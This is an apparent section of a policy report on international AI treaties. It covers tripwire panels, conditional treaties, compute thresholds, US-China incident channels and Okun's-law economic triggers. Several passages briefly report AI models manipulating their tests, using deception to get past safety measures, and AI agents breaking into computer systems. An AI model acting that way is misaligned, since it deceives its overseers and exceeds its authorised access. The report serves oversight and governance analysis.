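The panel could use a roster of experts like WHO's. Every signatory would approve a long list in advance, and members would be drawn from it by lot for each case, so a government would not know whom to lobby until the case began. Like the panel on job losses, this one would have to publish a probability by a fixed date. Its members should have no other duties towards the countries concerned, because such duties made WHO hesitate over Ebola.

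The panel could require larger majorities for stronger responses. A third of its members might be enough to send inspectors or issue an alert, while a limit on training might need two-thirds. In 2022, six of the fifteen members of the committee that considered mpox favoured declaring an emergency. Under a one-third rule, those six could have issued the intermediate alert that the Ebola reviewers had asked for, without relying on the Director-General to overrule the other nine.

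## What a tripwire would set off: conditional treaties and the US–China talks

A panel's finding that AI has crossed a threshold matters only if governments have agreed what to do next. They can sign a complete treaty whose strictest limits take effect only once AI crosses a tripwire, promise only to negotiate when that happens, or restrict AI now and use measurable conditions to decide when to lift the restrictions.

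| Design | What binds governments beforehand | What the tripwire does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign now, activate later | Monitoring and testing | Starts limits that are already in the text | A government may refuse to apply them once they are costly |
| Agree to negotiate | Very little | Starts talks | The talks may fail or take too long |
| Restrict now, release later | The limits themselves | Lifts the limits | Governments bear the cost before they see any harm |

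### Sign now, activate later

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty follows the first design. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews other proposals before setting out the treaty. Oversight would begin when a developer trained a model using more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. National AI safety institutes like Britain's AISI would then test the model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited auditors would check the developer's security and management. If the institutes determined the model posed an unacceptable risk, the developer's government would have to make sure the developer paused.

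The treaty would cover both military and civilian models, and it would need the United States and China to take part. Scholefield and colleagues leave it to the institutes to set the computing threshold. They don't define an unacceptable risk either, but suggest that the institutes could require developers to keep risks below stated figures. American nuclear regulators do this for reactors, with a target of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage a year.

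The draft is unclear about what happens when an institute can't tell whether a model poses an unacceptable risk, which is Karnofsky's grey zone. It requires the institutes to be convinced that a model does *not* pose such a risk, but it orders a pause only if they determine that it does. If doubt is enough for a pause, the treaty could halt almost every advanced model, because AISI has stated that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. If the institutes must first prove that a model is dangerous, the treaty may never lead to a pause.

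Other researchers disagree about whether a treaty should require proof of danger or proof of safety. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will need proof of danger. He suggests starting with evidence that would convince them, such as a trial in which novices try to make a weapon, and designing tests to match. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety, though they accept that nobody can yet explain how a model reaches its conclusions. This choice matters at least as much as the computing threshold in determining how often the treaty would halt development.

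*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes an earlier trigger. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, would have the two governments agree on warning signs that appear before a model is dangerous. These include rapid growth in the research AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, unusual increases in computing, and methods that make it harder to see what a model is doing. Developers would have to slow or pause specified work if these signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than the safeguards against it.

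Wagman thinks this is more realistic than negotiating a permanent speed limit, and she is probably right. But her list has no figures, so two laboratories could argue for months about whether growth was "rapid". The comparison with safeguards is also difficult because there is no accepted scale for measuring them.

### Promise only to negotiate

A weaker commitment obliges governments to meet when the tripwire goes off, but not to take any particular action. Article 4 of NATO's founding treaty, for example, requires the allies to consult whenever one of them believes that its security is under threat. Poland invoked it in September 2025 after Russian drones entered its airspace. The allies met the same day and announced extra air defences two days later, but they already had forces, commanders and plans. Governments dealing with an AI emergency would have none of these unless they prepared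 them in advance.

Environmental treaties show how to prepare. Scholefield and colleagues describe framework conventions, in which states accept broad duties and settle the details later in separate protocols. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its members to cooperate to protect the ozone layer but didn't require cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. The Montreal Protocol added those two years later. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas recommend that an AI convention list its future protocols from the start, with a timetable for negotiating each one. A tripwire could replace the timetable. For example, a rise in unemployment would oblige the parties to open talks on a particular protocol within a month.

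This design would be the easiest to sign, because it requires almost nothing of its signatories until the talks begin, but it would also be the slowest to have any effect. Two years is quick for a treaty, but developers released four leading AI models during the novice trial of 2025 alone. Finke similarly notes that ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, while AI progress is fast and exponential. He therefore wants restrictions to apply from the first stage, leaving only the conditions for lifting them to be decided later.

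### Restrict now and release later

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an immediate halt led by the United States and China, without waiting for a tripwire. They are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Their agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

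Governments would have to find the world's AI chips and bring nearly all of them under inspection. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. The limit is so low because a larger group of chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP quickly. At roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 1,000 chips would take 29 days, while 16 would take almost five years.

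Scher and colleagues would also ban some research. They admit that this is normally a bad idea, but better methods would otherwise let developers do about three times as much each year with the same amount of computing. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times their limit. At that rate of progress, a developer could match it within the limit after about 15 months (ln 4/ln 3 = 1.26 years). A model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would fit within the limit in a little over four years. A single invention can shorten these times without warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

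Scher and colleagues give three reasons not to delay a pause. Nobody can predict at what scale a model will become dangerous, so a limit that seems safe may already be too high. Chips are spreading, and governments may build secret facilities. The third reason, which matters most for economic triggers, is that once someone has trained a dangerous model, a limit on training no longer contains it, and governments must also control who runs it and for what. Scher and colleagues consider such controls more invasive and did not design their agreement around them.

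Growth and unemployment change only after firms have adopted AI, so the models that set off an economic tripwire would already exist. Stopping new training would prevent worse disruption but would not restore lost jobs. An economic tripwire therefore needs a response that covers using existing models as well as training new ones. Cyber triggers have the same problem. OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in September 2026, less than a year after MIRI published its draft. By the draft's own reasoning, it may already need stronger controls on use.

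The case for a halt depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. Under the decision rule p > C/L, a 10% chance justifies any response that costs less than a tenth of the loss it would prevent. When that loss is extinction, almost any response qualifies. But many experts think extinction is far less likely than that. The halt also might not prevent the whole loss, because a state outside the agreement or a secret project within it could still build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge both risks and accept that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign in 2025. They therefore also describe a staged version that begins with transparency and builds to the full halt.

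### Why the drafts count computing instead of growth or jobs

Most of the agreements that Scholefield and colleagues review use training compute as their first threshold, but the levels vary enormously. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by GCSP, a Geneva security institute, supports a much higher compute threshold than the treaty drafts do.

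| Proposal or law | Threshold (FLOP) | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty | 10²¹ | International regulation |
| Scher and colleagues, lower limit | 10²² | Approval and monitoring |
| Tolga Bilge's draft treaty | 10²³ | Only a joint international laboratory may train; a ban starts at 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Scher and colleagues, upper limit | 10²⁴ | A ban |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Extra duties for models with "systemic risk" |
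| GCSP article | 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ | Closer scrutiny, if the model also has abilities well beyond earlier ones |

The highest of these figures is up to a million times the lowest. Much of the gap exists because the thresholds serve different purposes. A government that wants to test the most powerful models can set its threshold near the frontier, but one that wants to stop progress has to set it well below the frontier.

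Unlike growth or unemployment, training compute raises no attribution problem, since an interest-rate rise cannot cause a training run. A limit also takes effect before the model exists, and inspectors can check it in two ways. For a language model, the total is roughly

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens in its training text. A model with 70 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors can compare this figure with how many chips the developer ran and for how long. If the chips did far more arithmetic than the declared models account for, the developer has some explaining to do.

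Nobody can tell from the amount of computing used to train a model whether anyone is in danger. Two models trained with the same amount may differ greatly in ability, and researchers still disagree about whether to count computing done after the main training run or when people use the model. Miotti and Wasil would review their threshold at least once a year to keep up with better methods, while other researchers would do so as often as every couple of months. Politicians would also struggle to explain to voters why a 25-digit number should halt an industry, while a threshold of 10% unemployment is easy to understand.

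A treaty could combine the two by using an economic or security tripwire to set when a limit starts and computing to define what it limits. None of the proposals discussed here does this with figures for growth, unemployment and misuse together. Scholefield and colleagues exclude labour-market risks because the plans they review don't address them. Anthropic's framework has figures for unemployment but not for growth or attacks. Scher and colleagues mention mass unemployment only as one problem leaders might want to solve before lifting the halt, and give no figure for it.

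### When to lift a limit

Finke grades possible release conditions against the four tests he proposes for them.

| Release condition | Tracks the real risk | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty | Has precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
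| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and resilience | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

No condition in the table scores high on both of the first two tests. Progress in safety and resilience tracks the risk best, but governments would have to agree on what counts as progress. Finke considers asking a council of experts, setting a list of unsolved technical problems, or requiring that a model resist paid testers' attempts to make it produce harmful output. In one such trial, a company's testers spent 3,000 hours without breaking all ten of its test cases. When the company opened the challenge to the public, several people broke all ten within five days.

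Of Finke's conditions, the absence of incidents is closest to the security triggers, but his grades for it look generous. He rates it "high" for ease of verification, but notes that it may be unclear whether the AI or the person using it caused an incident. He adds that someone who wanted to keep the limit could stage an incident. One public database recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025, so a rule requiring none would never be met, and the parties would have to agree on how severe an incident must be to count.

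A quiet period is also weak evidence for ending a restriction, even though a serious incident is a good reason to start one. Suppose that catastrophic incidents happen at random, at an average rate of r a year. The chance of seeing none in five years is e^(−5r), which is still 5% when r is 0.6, or one every 20 months. Five years without a catastrophe therefore can't exclude that rate at the usual 95% level. Those years would also test only models within the limit. Finke's most important objection is that they provide little evidence about the more powerful models that developers would build once the limit was gone.

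Finke himself recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out when AI development could safely resume. If the parties could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A party could also leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre has taken. Finke chose this period so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. He would drop the withdrawal clause if no such outsider existed, because countries do use these clauses. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has twice withdrawn from the Paris Agreement.

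### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Actual diplomacy has achieved much less than any of these designs propose. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), people who attended talks in Switzerland in 2024 recall that the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic concern and turned the discussion to American chip export controls. In November 2024, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Interest revived in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials in both countries.

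*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the dialogue on AI that officials held in September as the first, despite the earlier meeting in Switzerland. On 25 September, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced both a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. China confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

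Neither statement defines an incident or sets a threshold for reporting one. It is also unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had mentioned uncontrolled agents and cyber attacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. On 10 November he described the channel as a way for the two sides to alert each other to "serious incidents", and said he expected them to exchange methods of testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

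Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in any military decision that AI makes, but no written statement from the talks includes this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency, which reported only a general wish to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (volny.centrum.cz) asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the promise, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

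Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. The presidents are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Sky News Arabia reports that their governments have been quarrelling over trade rules and rare minerals in the run-up to the summit.

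### What the incident channel would need

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo expects one trigger for a report between the two governments to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face intrusion would have met Triolo's condition but probably not Chan's. Australia has reported that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal. A channel covering only American and Chinese computers would miss that case.

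The GCSP article's fuller definition covers stolen model weights, autonomous cyber attacks that cause harm, failed biological safeguards, models that use deception to get past safety measures, and a significant loss of control. Companies would have about 72 hours to report an incident. This list is good enough to start negotiations, though words such as "significant" would need to be defined with figures.

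Triolo adds that both governments first need laws requiring companies to report serious incidents to them, because neither can warn the other about an incident it hasn't heard about. China has rules on rapid reporting, while the US requirements that GCSP describes are state laws in California and New York.

Nuclear diplomacy suggests that countries can open a hotline before defining what they must report. Washington and Moscow opened theirs in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but didn't agree until 1971 on what each must report at once. That list included any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and unidentified objects on missile-warning systems. Eight years would be too long for AI, but the 1971 list is a useful model because it requires a report before anyone knows the cause. A hotline also helps only if someone answers, and China's defence minister declined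 a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

### Why both governments resist a slowdown

The American objections are about rivalry and money. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes Trump telling reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Trump would accept "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". VOA reports that in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent claims that AI attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

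Bessent is wrong about the best-documented cases. The spies of 2025 used Claude, an American model, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's. But his broader point has some merit, because a country that stopped alone would eventually face attacks from models better than any it could use for defence. That is a reason not to stop alone, but it isn't a reason to reject a treaty that would bind both countries.

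China's reasons are harder to establish. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi was more cautious, calling for AI to stay under human control, which neither supports nor rejects a slowdown. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals for limits as "a trap". Chris McGuire, a former American official, adds that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

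A limit could be a trap for either country, depending on its level. China has reason to fear a high limit, because the United States would keep its lead if both countries had to stop at today's best models. The United States has reason to fear a low one, because most of that lead would disappear if both had to return to 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues list this loss among the drawbacks of their plan.

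### Making a promise of restraint believable

Wagman argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. A simple game with invented figures shows how much confidence that takes. Each figure is one country's gain or loss compared with an open race.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This country holds back | +10 | −20 |
| This country races | +15 | 0 |

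In this game each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Now suppose that inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a country that races in breach of the agreement, and that the penalty costs it 20. Cheating is then worth 15 − 0.5 × 20 = 5 on average, which is less than the 10 from mutual restraint. If R is the gain from mutual restraint, S the loss from holding back alone and T the average gain from cheating, holding back is the better choice when the probability q that the rival will do the same satisfies

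q > S/(S + R − T).

Here the required confidence is 20/(20 + 10 − 5), or 80%. If inspectors catch 90% of cheats, it falls to 61%. Detecting cheating early also helps, because the other country can resume its own work before it falls far behind. If that reduces the loss S from 20 to 5, 50% confidence is enough, even with the original inspectors. As Wagman also argues, verification need not be perfect if cheating is risky and expensive enough.

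No inspection regime would help if a government expected to win the race. If mutual restraint were worth only 2 to Washington, cheating would still be worth 5, and holding back would never be the better choice. When Trump says that the winner takes everything, he may mean that losing would be terrible or that America will win, and verification can address only the first belief. Evidence that victory could itself end in disaster would do more to change his calculation than better inspectors.

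Penalties also have to be credible. Finke assumes that in the worst case the main penalty is damage to a country's reputation. Trade restrictions may work better. Scholefield and colleagues cite research finding that treaties are more effective when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement, and describe a plan in which members would restrict trade in AI products with countries that ignore the standards. Finke also mentions a technical solution in which each party holds a digital key to the others' AI data centres and can halt them by withholding it. This would make a promise very credible, but it is doubtful that either government would give a rival that power.

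A dormant treaty is also hard to trust. Governments give up nothing by complying before the tripwire goes off, so years of good behaviour are little evidence of what they will do afterwards. An American president can leave many agreements without asking Congress, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal. The deal's snapback provision, which restored UN sanctions, later worked only because other governments were still in it. China's partners also have doubts, because its record on the 2015 hacking agreement is disputed.

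The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a state can make a promise believable. It can tie its hands, so that breaking the promise later will hurt it, or it can accept a burden now that an insincere state would avoid. The trade penalties and digital keys tie a government's hands. A government could accept a burden now by admitting inspectors and registering its chips years before any limit applied, which would also shorten the time needed to detect cheating. It could do the same on a smaller scale through the incident channel. Promptly reporting an embarrassing failure at one of its own companies would be better evidence of its reliability than another joint statement.

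## Combining the triggers: a worked example with numbers

Before a government joins an agreement, it will want to know how often the agreement would bind it by mistake. That depends on how the agreement combines its triggers. The imaginary agreement below has one trigger each for growth, unemployment and security. Its thresholds and false-alarm rates are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

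| Trigger | Assumed threshold | Assumed chance of a false alarm in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Output is at least 4% higher than a year earlier and above its previous peak | 10% |
| Unemployment | The rate is at least two points above its lowest level of the past 24 months | 8% |
| Security | An AI-driven attacker gains administrator-level control of a listed critical system | 5% |

The unemployment figure is optimistic, since other shocks have caused two-point rises in about 15% of years in American history. A false security alarm might be an intrusion that investigators wrongly attribute to an AI.

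### How many triggers should have to go off?

Suppose at first that the false alarms are independent, so that one doesn't make another more likely. The chance of a year with none is 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.787, which leaves a 21% chance of at least one. The chance of at least two is 1.6%, and the chance of all three is 0.10 × 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.04%.

An agreement that required all three triggers would almost never restrain AI by mistake, but it would miss most real dangers. Suppose that when a danger is real, the growth trigger goes off 50% of the time, the unemployment trigger 60% and the security trigger 70%, again independently. All three then go off in only 21% of those cases (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7). The last column of the table assumes that one year in a hundred brings a real danger.

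| Governments act when | False alarm in a year | False alarm within ten years | Real dangers missed | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any trigger goes off | 21% | 91% | 6% | 4% |
| At least two go off | 1.6% | 15% | 35% | 29% |
| All three go off | 0.04% | 0.4% | 79% | 84% |

Under the rule p > C/L, a response that costs a twentieth of the loss it would prevent is worthwhile only if p exceeds 5%. In this example, p is just below 5% after one trigger and well above it after two. A response that costs a hundredth of the loss, such as sharing data, is worthwhile after any single trigger. The agreement can therefore use several rules at once and require more evidence for costlier responses.

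### When one shock sets off two triggers

False alarms are unlikely to be independent of each other. A war could cause a recession and bring a wave of cyber attacks, some of which investigators might wrongly blame on AI. If such shocks set off both the unemployment and security triggers in 2% of years, instead of the 0.4% that independence implies, the chance of at least two false alarms in a year rises from 1.6% to 2.9%.

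Real dangers can be linked too. 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese report on the International Monetary Fund's autumn forecasts, mentions the Fund's warning that an AI system running out of control, or a destructive cyber attack using AI, could destroy investors' confidence in AI. Investment and growth would then fall, so the same event that set off the security trigger would prevent the growth trigger from going off. A rule that required all three triggers would therefore be least likely to take effect after the worst attacks.

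Growth and unemployment also depend on each other, which is useful here. Fast growth normally reduces unemployment, so a year in which both rise sharply is unusual and needs an explanation.

### Okun's law

Economists call this link Okun's law, after Arthur Okun, who reported it in 1962. When output grows faster than its long-run trend, firms need more workers and unemployment falls. When it grows more slowly, unemployment rises. In its simplest form the law is

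Δu = −b × (g − g*),

where Δu is the change in the unemployment rate over a year, g is the growth of output, g* is trend growth, and b measures how strongly unemployment responds. The San Francisco Fed's *Interpreting Deviations from Okun’s Law* gives the usual American rule of thumb, in which two points of growth below trend add one point to unemployment, so b is one half.

*Okun's Law* (Ball, Leigh and Loungani, 2016) estimates b at 0.49 for the United States. An extra 1% of output raises employment by about 0.67%, and an extra 1% of employment lowers the unemployment rate by only 0.73 points, because a stronger job market also draws people into the labour force. Multiplying the two gives 0.49. The equation accounts for 72 to 80% of the yearly variation in American unemployment since 1948, depending on the method used to measure the trend.

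If b is one half and trend growth is 2%, growth of 6% should cut unemployment by 0.5 × (6 − 2) = 2 percentage points. If unemployment rises by one point instead, it is three points higher than the formula predicts.

| Invented case | Growth | Expected change in unemployment | Actual change | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recession | −2% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Ordinary boom | 6% | −2 | −2 | 0 |
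| AI replaces workers | 6% | −2 | +1 | 3 |
| AI raises output and nobody loses a job | 6% | −2 | 0 | 2 |

An unemployment trigger can't distinguish the case where AI replaces workers from the recession, and a growth trigger can't distinguish it from the ordinary boom. Watching both indicators separates all three. The unexplained part is not enough by itself, because it is also large in the last row, where AI makes everyone more productive and harms nobody.

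A better test, called "the pair" below, requires growth of at least 4% and a rise in unemployment of at least one point over the same four quarters. At least two points of unemployment are then unexplained. The pair can use a smaller rise than the separate unemployment trigger, which requires two points, because the growth condition already excludes recessions. Meeting both conditions wouldn't prove that AI is the cause, since a burst of immigration could also raise output and unemployment together. The agreement would therefore also need the comparisons between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs.

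The treaty should fix the trend rate in its text. Suppose AI pushes growth to 6% for several years and statisticians raise their estimate of the trend to match. The expected fall in unemployment then drops to zero, and the unexplained part in the third row shrinks from three points to one, even though just as many people have lost their jobs.

Each country also needs its own value of b. Ball and colleagues estimate 0.16 for Japan, where many firms traditionally offer lifetime employment, and 0.82 for Spain, where temporary contracts are common. With the same growth and trend, a one-point rise in unemployment would leave 1.6 points unexplained in Japan and 4.3 in Spain. Their study covers twenty rich countries but not China, which would need a separate estimate.

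### Testing the pair on past recoveries

The recoveries after the American recessions of 1990–91 and 2001 are hard cases for the pair, because output grew while unemployment kept rising. In the first six quarters of the 1991 recovery, the economy grew at 3.1% a year and unemployment rose by 0.8 points, according to the economics blog TheMoneyIllusion. Over the same period from 2001, the economy grew at 1.8% a year and unemployment rose by a full point. On the assumptions above, the unexplained rise was 1.6 points in the first recovery and about 0.9 points in the second. Neither recovery would have set off the pair, because unemployment never rose by a full point in a year when growth reached 4%.

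Ball and colleagues argue that hiring was weak in these "jobless recoveries" because growth was weak, not because Okun's law had broken down, as many economists thought. Output grew by an average of 7.6% in the first year of the eight recoveries between 1945 and 1990, but by only 2.6% in the three since then. This supports pairing the growth and unemployment triggers, since it suggests that fast growth with rising unemployment would be a real departure from the past.

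The growth threshold has to be well above trend for the combined trigger to work. A trigger that required only positive growth and rising unemployment would have given false alarms after the 1990–91 and 2001 recessions, even if officials had waited several quarters for confirmation.

The pandemic shows why the paired trigger must measure growth and unemployment over the same months. In the second quarter of 2021, output was about 12% higher than a year earlier and had just passed its old peak. Unemployment was 5.9%, still 2.4 points above its low of February 2020. The agreement's separate growth and unemployment triggers would both have gone off during an ordinary reopening. The paired trigger would not have, because unemployment had fallen by about seven points over the same four quarters.

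The pandemic also shows why the growth condition is useful. In the year to the third quarter of 2020, output fell by about 2% and unemployment rose by 5.2 points. Okun's law accounts for only two of those points. A trigger based only on the unexplained part would have counted the remaining three as an effect of AI, but they arose because the closures hit restaurants, hotels and other labor-intensive businesses especially hard.

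The closest recent case was in 2025. Bloomberg's *Unprecedented ‘Jobless Boom’ Tests Limits of US GDP Expansion* (2026) notes that employment barely grew that year, although forecasters put economic growth at 2.7%, and that this time no recession had come first. Fortune (2026) reports several possible reasons besides AI, including fewer available workers, uncertainty about government policy and earlier overhiring. The combined trigger would not have gone off, because growth was too slow and unemployment rose by less than a percentage point. It would not go off now either, because unemployment is lower than it was a year ago.

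### What the pair would miss

A collapse in AI investment is the most likely event that the paired growth and unemployment triggers would miss. *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026) describes an IMF scenario in which companies are disappointed by AI's profits and cut their spending sharply, lowering American output by 1.8% and world output by 1.1% by 2028. Okun's law implies that US unemployment would rise by about 0.9 percentage points. Growth and employment would fall together, as in any recession, so the paired triggers would not fire.

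Many of the jobs at risk exist only because of the boom. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reports that American factories have added 101,000 jobs this year and construction firms 95,000, partly because companies are building so many data centres. For an alignment agreement, it is mostly right that the triggers don't fire in a slump, since a slump calls for relief payments rather than limits on AI.

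A collapse in AI investment could also hide displacement that was already happening. Suppose growth is 5% and unemployment is up by one point, so both triggers are met and 2.5 points are unexplained. AI investment then collapses and growth falls to 1%. By Okun's law, the slowdown adds two points to unemployment, which is now up by three. The unexplained part is still 2.5 points, but the growth trigger is no longer met because growth is below 4%. When growth is slow, a large unexplained rise in unemployment should therefore still lead to an inquiry, though not to restrictions.

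Displaced workers who stop looking for a job are harder to detect. American output grew so slowly from late 2011 to late 2014 that Ball and colleagues would have expected unemployment to rise slightly relative to its long-run level. It fell by almost three points instead, because an unusual number of people had left the labour force. A change of that size could cancel out the whole effect of AI in the example above. The link between output and employment stayed much more stable over those years, so the agreement should include the same test for the number of people with jobs.

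AI could also replace many workers without pushing growth to 4%. If firms use it mainly to do existing work a little more cheaply, unemployment may rise while the economy grows by only 2.5%. Lowering the growth threshold would catch this case but would bring back the false alarms of the early 1990s.

### Which triggers need confirmation

Economic triggers can wait for several quarters of data. Firms take time to hire when output grows, so a single quarter understates the effect on unemployment. In quarterly American data, Ball and colleagues find that an extra 1% of output lowers unemployment by 0.29 percentage points in the same quarter, but by 0.44 points when they include the effects of growth in the previous two quarters.

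Such delays explain much of the apparent conflict between growth and unemployment in recent years. The Cleveland Fed's *Reconciling Recent Strong Output Growth with Rising Unemployment* (2026) examines the three years from mid-2022, when growth was mostly solid but unemployment drifted upwards. In a quarter-by-quarter comparison, the usual relationship seemed to have reversed. Once the analysis included growth and changes in unemployment over the previous two quarters, the recent figures were no longer unusual.

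Confirmation reduces false alarms, though perhaps by less than hoped. If a false crossing has a 50% chance of lasting another quarter, only one in eight lasts four quarters in a row. But each reading covers a whole year and shares three quarters of data with the one before it, so the chance may be higher. If it is 75%, about four in ten false crossings would last that long. The wait would also leave time for GDP revisions.

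If unemployment is rising by one percentage point a year and governments wait three extra quarters to act, about 1.3 million more Americans will be unemployed. That is a reason to start relief payments immediately, but a weaker reason to restrict AI.

A security trigger should be able to start a response on its own. A dangerous intrusion can do its damage in days and may never show up in GDP. None of the AI attacks of 2025 and 2026 had a visible effect on growth or unemployment, so none would have triggered a response under an agreement that required economic confirmation. Investigators should still confirm the attack first, which takes days rather than quarters.

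### From sharing data to restricting AI

The imaginary agreement could respond in three steps.

| Response | When the economy sets it off | When a security event sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Share data: developers preserve their logs, and governments exchange records of AI use and computing | The growth or unemployment trigger goes off in any quarter | A credible report of an AI-driven attack |
| Open talks on a limit that negotiators have already drafted | The pair holds for two quarters running | Investigators confirm the attack |
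| Restrict AI | The pair holds for four quarters running, and a panel finds that AI is probably the cause | A temporary limit starts on confirmation; the panel decides within 30 days whether it continues |

An invented country shows how the economic side would work.

| Quarter | Growth over the past year | Change in unemployment over the past year | Unexplained | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | −0.3 | 0.2 | None |
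| 2 | 4.4% | +0.4 | 1.6 | Share data |
| 3 | 5.2% | +1.0 | 2.6 | Share data |
| 4 | 5.8% | +1.1 | 3.0 | Open talks |
| 5 | 6.0% | +1.0 | 3.0 | Talks continue |
| 6 | 6.0% | +1.2 | 3.2 | Panel considers restrictions |

The governments have two quarters of shared data before the talks begin, and six months of talks before the panel has to decide. One good quarter would restart the count but not end the data sharing.

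### Brakes instead of pauses

A restriction need not be a pause. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Felipe Calero (2026) argues for brakes that governments can tighten or loosen as evidence arrives. He wants to gain time in what he calls the "critical window", when AI is close enough to a dangerous ability for people to prepare well but does not yet have it.

Suppose AI will enter such a window in 24 months and leave it six months later. A six-month pause today would move the window to months 30 to 36, so people would still have only six months inside it. Halving the speed of progress inside the window would instead give them twelve months.

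Calero thinks a short pause may even do slight harm. Researchers keep improving their methods during the pause, and chip makers their chips. When the pause ends, developers can use all these improvements at once, so progress is faster than usual for a while. If better methods alone make computing go three times as far each year, a six-month pause builds up a gain of about 1.7 times (the square root of 3). If this catch-up coincides with the critical window, people would have less than six months to prepare.

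This argument is based on simple curves, without data from an actual pause. Calero notes that a shortage of chips could make the catch-up smaller. But a pause that ends too early gains little even if progress resumes at its normal speed, with no catch-up.

For sudden dangers, he would cap each company's annual computing for research and development. He cites an estimate, from one company in one year, that final training runs take about a tenth of this computing. The rest goes to experiments and other research that produce better methods, so a limit on training runs alone would leave most of that work unrestricted. He would add a rising tax just below the cap and a separate limit on single training runs. Companies could earn a higher cap by showing that they can manage faster progress safely.

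For unemployment, Calero proposes a tax on AI use that rises with the model's ability. Unlike a limit on training, it would affect models that already exist, which is what an economic trigger needs. He is less sure of this proposal. Nobody has a good measure of a model's ability for tax purposes, and more capable models may not be the ones that replace workers. If the tax is too high, firms can switch to open-weight models on their own computers. The tax would probably slow displacement only a little.

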